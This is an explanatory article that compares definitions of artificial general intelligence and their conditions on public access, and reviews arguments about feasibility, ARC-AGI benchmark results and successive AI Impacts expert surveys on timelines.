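# Whether artificial general intelligence will be built, and whether the public will be able to use it

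## What counts as general AI, and what counts as publicly available

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, from drafting contracts to proving theorems. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. Several AI companies have since said they intend to build such a system.

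A company or state could build general AI without letting outsiders use it, though public discussion often treats building it and making it available as a single question. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, which is at first stored on the developer's own machines. Staff can use the model there immediately. Everyone else has to wait until the developer opens it to customers over the internet or publishes the weights for download, and nothing technical forces the developer to do either.

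The dates given for "AGI" come from surveys and forecasting questions that use their own definitions, which differ on access as well as ability. Comparing any two dates therefore requires checking the wording behind them.

### Definitions that concern ability alone

Some of the most quoted dates come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a poll of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Its main term is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to set aside tasks for which being human is a requirement, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. It also told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". The definition requires very broad ability, since "every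 task" includes plumbing and surgery as well as office work. It doesn't require public access, so a machine that only its owner could use would still qualify if it met the standard for quality and cost.

AI Impacts asked a smaller group of respondents a different question, which was when full automation of labor (FAOL) will arrive, meaning that for any occupation people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have FAOL, yet respondents placed FAOL 69 years later. The definition requires only that such machines could be built, so a machine that nobody sells could meet it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under its authors' direction, nevertheless describes FAOL as requiring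 economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may also have read adoption into the question. If so, the 69-year gap reflects how they interpreted the phrase, and one cannot use it to estimate how long a finished system would stay out of public hands.

The abbreviation HLMI can also mislead, because its definition varies. In their chapter on definitions, Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it is much easier to satisfy than one that requires "every task".

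Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, set out in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rank general systems by how they compare with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, rather than setting a single threshold. The ranking does not include physical work. An "Emerging" AGI matches or slightly outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each task's comparison group includes only people with the relevant skill, so the standard for English prose is set by literate adults who are fluent in English. Morris and colleagues think "Competent" best fits most earlier notions of AGI.

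One of the six principles Morris and colleagues propose for defining AGI is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". They argue that showing a system can do the tasks should be enough, because requiring deployment would bring in law, social acceptance and safety policy, none of which affects what the system can do. They criticize OpenAI's 2018 charter on this ground. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which they take to imply that a system must be deployed before its economic value can appear. The charter could equally be read as a claim about ability. Either way, their own scale has a drawback, because outsiders can rate only the systems they can examine. The 2023 table accordingly records that no *public* system had yet reached "Competent".

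*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It measures this in ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' model of human mental abilities, based on a century of test results. Each domain contributes up to 10% of the total score, and 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories.

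*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the domain scores, because strength in one domain can hide complete absence in another. This is correct, since a system that was perfect in nine domains but couldn't retain anything new would score 90%. But averaging affects only how close a system appears to AGI, not the threshold for reaching it, because no system can score 100% with a zero in any domain. The score has a more serious gap, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies in a comparison of families of definitions. It leaves out autonomous agency, and the definition doesn't settle whether good answers to a tester's prompts are enough. A system might therefore pass every test and still be unable to run a project for a month. *AGI*, a short briefing from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, includes that ability by reserving the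 term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects lasting months.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation. Neither their definition nor the newer scheme of Burnell and colleagues includes a condition on access. Burnell and colleagues propose ten faculties of their own, including attention, metacognition and social cognition. They would use unpublished tasks to compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, a less demanding comparison group than the skilled adults of the Levels. They would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools. A developer that kept the best tools or the longest computing runs for its own staff could therefore have an AGI internally while selling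 the same model in a form that does not qualify.

### Definitions with a condition on access

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists and other specialists, together with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Its definition of general AI, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requires a "commercially available AI system" that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025. Inference, or running the trained model, must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

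LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI in two ways, since it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. It is much harder to meet on access, because it requires a commercial system. A laboratory could run such a system privately for years, and use it to design the next one, without meeting the definition. The panel's forecast is also, strictly, about opinion, since panelists estimate when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. A footnote in the same publication sets a different standard, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, though it also requires a commercial system.

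Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has two much-cited questions about general AI. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed by a user, Anthony (2020). In the version on Metaculus (2023), a single system must do several things that a typical college-educated person can do easily. It must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human by conversation, at the level of a minor competition prize, and score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an American college-entrance exam and learn an old Atari game from the screen image. Few people would call such a system AGI without the qualifier "weakly".

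The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has criteria that only some humans could meet, according to the copy on Manifold, another forecasting site. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, in which the participants may send images and audio as well as text. It must also control a robot that assembles a scale model car from written instructions, a requirement that alone makes this question very different from LEAP's. Finally, it must meet thresholds on academic questions and programming problems.

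Both Metaculus titles include the phrase "devised, tested, and publicly announced", which requires an announcement but not a release. A system doesn't count while its developer keeps it secret, but once announced it counts even if the developer refuses to sell it. A Metaculus date can therefore fall after the system first exists and before anyone outside the developer can use it.

Some definitions of general AI depend on actual use, not just availability. METR lists one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires world economic growth of 10%. A publicly available system that few customers wanted would meet neither definition.

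### Why two different dates can both be right

Sarma and colleagues sort these targets into stages. Capability existence comes when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that made it. Operational deployment comes when widely used products or workflows incorporate the ability. The onset of societal transformation comes when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. In their example, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both predictions can be right because they concern different stages.

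The time between the stages is uncertain. The productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system might speed its own deployment. They also report that people in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data and definition, so differences in definition do not explain all the disagreement.

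Public access, which is not one of the three stages, comes somewhere after capability existence, but a model can be on sale long before many workplaces have reorganized any of their work around it. Transformation could also come without public access. A company that ran AGI only on its own premises and sold the medicines or software it produced might alter whole industries, and a state that used AGI privately to design weapons would alter the balance of power.

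### Degrees of access

"Available" covers a range of arrangements, and five are worth separating:

1. Internal only: the developer's own staff, or the state agency in charge, use the system and nobody else does.
2. Vetted access: the developer also admits customers or testers whom it has chosen.
3. General access with some abilities blocked: anyone may sign up, but the system refuses certain kinds of work or the developer serves a restricted version.
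4. General access to everything the system can do.
5. Open weights: the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them.

In ordinary speech, the public can use a system once anyone can sign up, but the public version may not count as AGI if some of its abilities are blocked. LEAP's definition covers every non-physical occupation, so a version that refused most of a computer-security tester's work would not qualify, even if the company's unrestricted internal model did. Open weights give the public more lasting access because the developer cannot take them back, whereas it can close a hosted service overnight.

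The next table shows which arrangements would satisfy each definition, for a system that already meets the bar on ability and cost.

| Definition | Secret | Announced but withheld | Sold to chosen customers | On general sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, FAOL, Levels of AGI, the score of Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus, both questions | No | Yes | Yes, if announced | Yes |
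| LEAP | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| $100 billion in profits | Only if internal use earns enough | Only if internal use earns enough | Only if they pay enough | Only if enough people buy |

Whether the public can use a system also depends on price and country. If an hour of a lawyer's time costs $100, a system at LEAP's ceiling could cost $500 to run for the same work. A large firm in a hurry might pay that, but a tenant facing eviction could not. The ceiling applies only to running costs, and the seller may charge more. A developer may also offer a system in only some countries, and a government may ban its export or import. A definition of "the public" should therefore specify a place, and preferably a budget.

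### From the chance of building to the chance of using

Forecasters mostly report a median, the date by which they think it as likely as not that the event will have happened. AI Impacts' headline years are also 50% points, but on a curve that averages all the respondents' curves. A conditional forecast is a probability or date that assumes something else happens. In LEAP, the experts' median year for AGI is 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives an 80% chance that it does. A forecaster who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not 50%.

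The two questions about AGI are linked in the same way. Let B be the year in which someone first builds AGI, and R the year in which the public can first use one. Since R cannot come before B, the chance of public AGI by year t is

P(R ≤ t) = Σ P(B = s) × P(R ≤ t | B = s), summed over every year s up to t.

The chance that the public can use AGI by a target date is a sum over the years up to that date. Each year adds the chance that AGI is first built that year, multiplied by the chance that a system built then is released to the public by the target date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a first AGI is 10% in each of 2028, 2029 and 2030, and that the chance of public release by the end of 2030 is 80% for a system built in 2028, 60% for one built in 2029 and 20% for one built in 2030. The chance of public AGI by the end of 2030 is then 8% + 6% + 2% = 16%, while the chance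 that AGI exists by then is 30%. A single release rate for all three years would be a poor substitute, because a system built late has little time to be released before the target date.

The release term covers any developer's AGI. If the first builder keeps its system in-house and a competitor starts selling an equally capable one two years later, the public has AGI from that later date. The probability of release also depends on the degree of access, the price and the country, and it will usually be higher for release to vetted customers than for release to everybody.

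Not every published forecast can be used for the first term. An HLMI date belongs there because HLMI is defined by whether a system exists, although the system must meet a very demanding standard. A LEAP date does not belong there because it already includes commercial availability, and multiplying it by a further chance of release would count the same obstacle twice. A Metaculus date leaves out any period of secrecy before the announcement but still needs a release term for what happens afterward.

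## Arguments over whether general AI can be built

Few critics of AI argue that AGI is impossible, which would also settle the question of public access. Their disagreements with optimists are easier to follow if one separates three claims. The weakest is that AGI is possible in principle, by any method and over any length of time. A stronger claim is that present methods, chiefly the training of large language models (networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text), will produce it. The strongest is that they already have. Several of the best-known critics accept that AGI is possible but think language models will never amount to it.

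### The argument from the brain

Brains already do the cognitive work that definitions of AGI refer to, and they appear to be physical objects that obey the same laws as everything else. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues from this that the human brain is a machine and that people will before long be able to emulate it, which means reproducing its workings closely enough that the copy does what the original would have done. An emulation would be human-level AI, so he concludes that such AI will arrive before long, "absent defeaters", which are events that prevent this, such as a nuclear war. Without a list of defeaters, almost any failure could count as one. The physics of brains also gives no reason to expect emulation before long.

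A claim about possibility in principle can do without the date and without the copying. It needs only these steps:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. The brain's physical activity does human cognitive work.
3. Given enough time and knowledge, people could build another physical system that does the same work.
4. Therefore AGI is possible.

Anyone who believes that reasoning depends on a non-physical soul will reject step 2, but most of the serious objections are to step 3. In favour of step 3, evolution produced such a system without a designer, so a complete theory of the mind can't be a requirement. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* that complexity could make it impossible to explain a mind in terms of its physical parts, even if it consists of nothing else. That would limit what neuroscience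 could explain, but engineers might still train a system they couldn't explain, as they already do with language models.

The definitions of AGI in use concern what a system can do, so an objection to AGI has to show that the system's work would suffer. According to *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, perhaps the most debated premise is that an emulation could have a conscious mind, or else that human intelligence doesn't need one. But an unconscious machine that drafted contracts and proved theorems as well as people would still qualify as AGI. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller claim that training on text alone cannot, even in principle, teach a system meaning. If they're right, a system trained that way wouldn't understand a contract it drafted, but the contract might still be good.

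### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known mathematical objection in 1961, and sceptics still rely on it, as in *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025). It starts from a theorem of Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a machine can derive theorems mechanically. If a formal system F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that is true but that F cannot prove. Lucas's reasoning then runs:

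1. Whatever mathematics a given computer can produce corresponds to the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the computer cannot prove F's sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So no computer can do everything that the mathematician can.

Step 3 is too strong. The mathematician can show that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that conditional too. To assert G outright, she has to know that F is consistent, and nobody has a way to check this for a system as complicated as her own mind, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper. People also contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem places no limit on inconsistent systems.

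The physicist Roger Penrose later combined a version of this argument with a proposal that the brain's physics includes a process no computer can reproduce. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in some sense, just not the sense captured by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. So even if Penrose is right, step 3 of the argument from the brain still holds, but engineers would have to build something other than a digital computer, and every present method would fail. Lucas and Penrose make claims about behaviour, not consciousness. But very few working mathematicians ever need to do what they describe, which is to settle the Gödel sentence of one's own mind, and it is far from the work in any definition of AGI.

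### Skill and complex systems

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that expertise doesn't consist in following rules. A learner changes gear at the speed the instructor recommended, whereas an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road, and usually couldn't write down how. This was a good objection to the AI programs of the time, which researchers built from explicit rules and facts. It is harder to apply to neural networks, which learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules. Dreyfus's view that human skill depends on having a body and human concerns still applies. That could matter a great deal for HLMI, which includes physical work, and less for definitions that leave it out.

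In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible. As Rapaport (2023) reconstructs their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and they hold that nobody can predictively model complex systems. They argue that the behaviour of such systems depends on much more than their last few states, and that averaging over space and time loses information about them, so statistical models never fit them properly.

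Rapaport replies that this is at most a practical impossibility with today's mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith write of "any known type" of mathematical model, so to rule out AGI in principle they would need a further premise that no other type is possible. Rapaport also denies that AGI requires emulation, because a system can produce the same results as a person by different means. Nor do the results have to be perfect, since people's aren't. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but no human driver has ever been that reliable.

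They hold that mastery of language is necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that no adequate source of training data for it exists. The second claim has become harder to defend, because language models have since learned from text to converse on nearly any subject. One could answer that this falls short of mastery, but that answer needs examples of failure, which are getting scarcer. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) writes that he tries to get silly answers out of AI models as a hobby, and that this keeps getting harder with the leading models.

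### A claimed proof of intractability

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more precise objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, but claim to have proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could keep up.

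Their proof concerns a task called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw examples of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation s and a behaviour b, from a probability distribution D. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, whose response to a new situation is suitable more often than a random choice would be:

P(A(s) ∈ B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all behaviours, B_s the set of those suitable in situation s, and n the size of the input. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer may also fail most of the time, provided her chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that. A machine slightly better than guessing would meet this very low standard, and van Rooij and colleagues also allow the engineer idealised conditions. If building even such a machine under those conditions were intractable,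 building real AGI would seem hopeless.

The argument that AI-by-Learning is intractable relies on earlier work showing that another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, is intractable. In that problem, the solver receives inputs paired with one-bit answers and must determine whether some short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could apply it to these pairs and solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly by checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Therefore, according to the argument, no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

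*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the mistake in that connection. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the statement of the task, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones in which a cryptographic function has scrambled the answers beyond recovery. A method could learn well from human behaviour and fail completely on those distributions. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

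Guerzhoy substitutes "images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs, for human behaviour in the proof. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Real learning systems succeed on such tasks because their designs suit the structure of the data. A short account of the theorem in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language studies, includes the qualification that it holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". With that qualification, the theorem supports little of what the headline claims.

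Repairing the proof would require defining human behaviour mathematically and then showing that behaviour so defined is hard to learn. One suggestion is that people can carry out any algorithm, including algorithms that nobody could infer from inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy doubts this argument because people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper, and a learner that sees the written steps has an easier job. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Even a repaired proof would not fit human behaviour well, because results of this kind describe how difficulty grows as a problem grows without limit, and learning human behaviour is a problem of roughly fixed size.

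The argument from the brain also applies to intractability. Evolution is a physical process that produced organisms with human-level language. Guerzhoy argues in his 2026 paper that if no physical process can feasibly do this, then either P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false and which would make many apparently intractable problems tractable, or humanity is the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. The accident isn't logically absurd, since anyone discussing it would have to exist where it happened, but it is a lot to assume in order to keep an objection to AI. This reply counters the general claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable, but not the narrower claim that machines can't learn it from recorded human behaviour, because evolution didn't produce it that way.

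### Whether present methods are enough

None of these objections gives much reason to think AGI is impossible. But the argument from the brain doesn't favour any particular method of building AGI, so someone who doubts that language models will lead to it can still accept the argument.

The case for continuing with present methods rests on scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls along a regular curve as its developers add computing power, data and parameters. Sarma and colleagues report that optimists argue this pattern has held over several orders of magnitude, that nobody has given a principled reason why it should break at any particular scale, and that the resulting models are competent in fields as different as medicine and programming. If human-written text runs short, developers can train on machine-generated text. If the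 model alone falls short, they can give it search and other software tools, and let it work through a problem before answering.

The curve measures error at predicting text, however, and AGI requires more than that. According to one estimate cited by Sarma and colleagues, developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear how far machine-generated text can replace it. Models have also failed on problems unlike their training examples. Much of the published evidence for this comes from models of 2024 or earlier, though, and they may have failed because of the method itself or only because it had not yet been scaled up enough. In a 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), most respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

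Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has been the most prominent of these sceptics. He argues that systems which generate text piece by piece lack a model of the physical world, grounding in the senses, and the ability to plan. He proposes a network that learns from observations of the world to predict abstract descriptions of it instead of the next word. He still held this view in September 2026, when the French magazine *Alliancy* reported him as saying that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence.

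Guerzhoy sorted sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they imply and found that a surprising number, including LeCun's, were about learning. Some simple text predictors can't represent the mechanism a task requires. For example, a program that looks only at a fixed number of preceding words can never add two numbers of arbitrary length. Large neural networks have no such obvious limit, and a large enough one could in principle contain a model of the physical world. Whether it would acquire one from a feasible amount of text is an empirical question, and the answer may change as developers train on video and on the results of a system's own actions.

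Other researchers list more specific gaps. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named several in an April 2026 interview summarized in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He said that models don't learn from experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and make elementary reasoning errors even though they can do very difficult things, and that they need to be more consistent. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave an overlapping list to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, prominently including models' inability to remember what they are told. Karpathy thought the problems would take about a decade to work through, while Hassabis expects AGI by 2028 or 2029.

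How much this counts against "present methods" depends partly on what the term covers. If a developer attaches a store of notes to a language model and trains it to consult them, LeCun's side can say that the language model wasn't enough, and the optimists can say that they always expected such improvements. Sarma and colleagues also describe a stricter sceptical view that avoids this ambiguity, namely that current systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the designs that would.

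As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, and it did so after a single prompt with no details. When he asked for a better model, it tried a range of improvements, with some success. The model it produced was poor, as expected with so little computing power, and he notes that the exercise doesn't show AI having radically new ideas. It does suggest that the routine part of inventing a successor is no longer an obstacle. He adds that researchers sometimes find good ideas just by trying many things.

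### ARC-AGI, a barrier that fell twice

According to Sarma and colleagues, the best evidence on scaling would come from how well very expensive future models do on tasks that are really new to them. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test of such tasks in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI). He thought most AI tests rewarded knowledge and practice, and he wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar.

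A task in the first two versions consists of a few pairs of small grids made of coloured squares. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every enclosed shape with yellow or dropping loose squares to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid. People can usually do this. Memorizing earlier tasks helps little because the rules differ.

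Version 2 came out in 2025 with harder tasks, and early scores were around 3%. Figures collected by Sarma and colleagues show that by 20 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached roughly 85% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 roughly 70%. The best scores have since reached about 95%. Sarma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gains came from better abstract reasoning or from techniques fitted to this kind of puzzle. Their doubt is reasonable, and a test in a new format is the obvious way to address it.

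In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released version 3 of its ARC-AGI test, which puts an AI system into small turn-based games without instructions. The system has to experiment to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, and its score depends partly on how many moves it uses compared with people. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that humans could solve every game, while the best AI model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

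Those figures come from ARC Prize's standard harness. A harness is the software around the model, which passes it each screen of the game, decides how much of the earlier play it can still see and sends its moves back. The standard one is the same for every company's models. On the same day, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for Astra on a second harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long session. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore comes from the harness, not from progress over time, and the 99.9% isn't comparable with the 0.5% of March because the March models didn't have that help. If better handling of past information removes nearly all the remaining errors, then much of Astra's difficulty in these games was keeping track of events, which is one of the gaps on Hassabis's list, and engineers closed it here without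 replacing the language model.

When ARC Prize published the scores, it said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Chollet had explained in December 2024, after an OpenAI model did well on version 1, that he doesn't equate passing ARC-AGI with achieving AGI. He thinks AGI will have arrived only when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. Sceptics may find this standard sensible, while optimists may suspect that it will keep being raised. Still, the games are short, self-contained and involve no other people, so a high score is weak evidence that a system could run a clinical trial. The history of the tests is also strong evidence against treating a low score on a new benchmark as a sign of a permanent limit, since scores on version 3 rose from under 1% to well over half in six months.

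### Uneven ability and the claim that AGI is already here

Researchers call the ability of current systems "jagged" because it is very high on some tasks and poor on others that look no harder to a person. The term comes from a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues summarize. Compared with colleagues who had no AI, consultants with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but did substantially worse on tasks outside it.

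AI systems' abilities are uneven, which makes it hard to say how close AGI is. If a system outperforms people in 80% of fields, the rest might take a year, or they might include a problem that nobody can solve. Some critics conclude that AGI isn't a coherent target. Sarma and colleagues reply that "all tasks at expert level" is a clear standard, however uneven the progress towards it. Under a strict definition like this, whether a system counts as AGI depends on its worst abilities, though the public tends to judge it by its best. Those worst abilities are getting harder to identify in advance. Conitzer says it is now very hard to find concrete tasks that AI researchers are sure machines won't manage soon.

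Some people think general AI has already been built. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued this in the journal *Nature* in early 2026. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a notice of their article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, lists the objections they answer, including that language models merely parrot their training text, lack models of the world, lack agency and make things up. Chen and colleagues argue that machines should be held to the same standard as individual people, who are granted general intelligence even though no one is expert in everything or free of error. Astra's scores drew new attention to the idea that September, when the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* ran an article headlined "AGI has arrived". The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, disputed that Astra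 qualifies.

Much of this dispute is about how to define AGI. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" classed ChatGPT as an "Emerging" AGI in 2023, but two years later GPT-5 was little more than halfway to AGI on the scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues. No machine comes near HLMI, and nobody has demonstrated a system that meets the LEAP panel's narrower standard, which covers only non-physical work.

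The choice among these definitions depends partly on what one values. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of AGI carry incompatible values and assumptions. For example, someone interested in humanity's place in nature, as Chen and colleagues are, has reason to compare machines with an ordinary person, while a finance ministry worried about tax revenue has more reason to ask whether machines can take over whole occupations. Chen and colleagues' definition also settles the question of public access, since anyone who signed up could use the chatbots they have in mind.

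## Surveys of AI researchers

One way to estimate when AGI will arrive is to ask AI researchers. The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. In the latest round, researchers as a group gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or machines better and cheaper than people at every task, would be feasible by 2042. Others in the same round answered a question about occupations instead of tasks, and as a group they gave even odds by 2098.

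### How the answers become a date

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace's team writes individually to every researcher it can reach who has recently published in certain leading venues. The team began with two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and has used six venues since 2023. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents about $50 each. To keep the survey to about 15 minutes, the team put most questions to only a random subset of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL), the question about occupations.

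The timing questions come in two forms, and each respondent sees only one. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, they estimate the chance that HLMI will be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both forms give three points on a curve that shows how the chance rises over time.

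In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) fit a gamma distribution to each person's points. Gamma distributions are a standard family of curves for waiting times, each determined by two numbers, a shape and a scale. They then average everyone's curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

Take an invented respondent, Ana, who answers the fixed-probabilities form with 6, 20 and 47 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of θ years gives this chance that HLMI is feasible within t years:

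F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

With θ = 12, the curve gives 9% at 6 years, 50% at 20 years and 90% at 47 years, very close to Ana's answers. If she had received the fixed-years form and held the same view, she would have answered about 20%, 50% and 92% for 10, 20 and 50 years.

Two more invented people, Ben and Carla, have curves of the same shape. Ben gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 5 years, and Carla gives it a 50% chance within 101 years.

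| Years after the survey | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 26% | 0% | 10% |
| 19 | 47% | 99% | 4% | 50% |

The group's 50% year is therefore 19 years away, although the three personal 50% dates are on average 42 years away. The group reaches 10% after only 3 years, almost entirely because of Ben. The same thing can happen with thousands of respondents. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 10% in 2027, but a minority with very early dates could have produced that figure, so a typical researcher may not have given HLMI a 10% chance by then.

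A gamma curve also always rises to 100% eventually, so a respondent who thinks HLMI will probably never arrive can only be represented by a curve that rises very slowly. The averaged results therefore include no probability that HLMI never arrives.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The choice of summary can affect the result. In the first round, the median time to a 50% chance of FAOL was 100 years, or 2116, according to a table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), but the averaged curve reached 50% in 2136. Part of the 20-year difference may come from the two forms of the question, since the averaged curve combines both.

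### The dates from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, using answers it had collected in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, leaving 1,580 respondents after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years |
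|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues give 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 round, a year later than the figure published with the newest results.

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 between the first round and the last. Eight years of that drop are due to time passing between the two rounds, and the other 19 to a change of opinion. Nearly all of that change came after the summer of 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the 50% year moved further in those 14 months than in all the other intervals combined.

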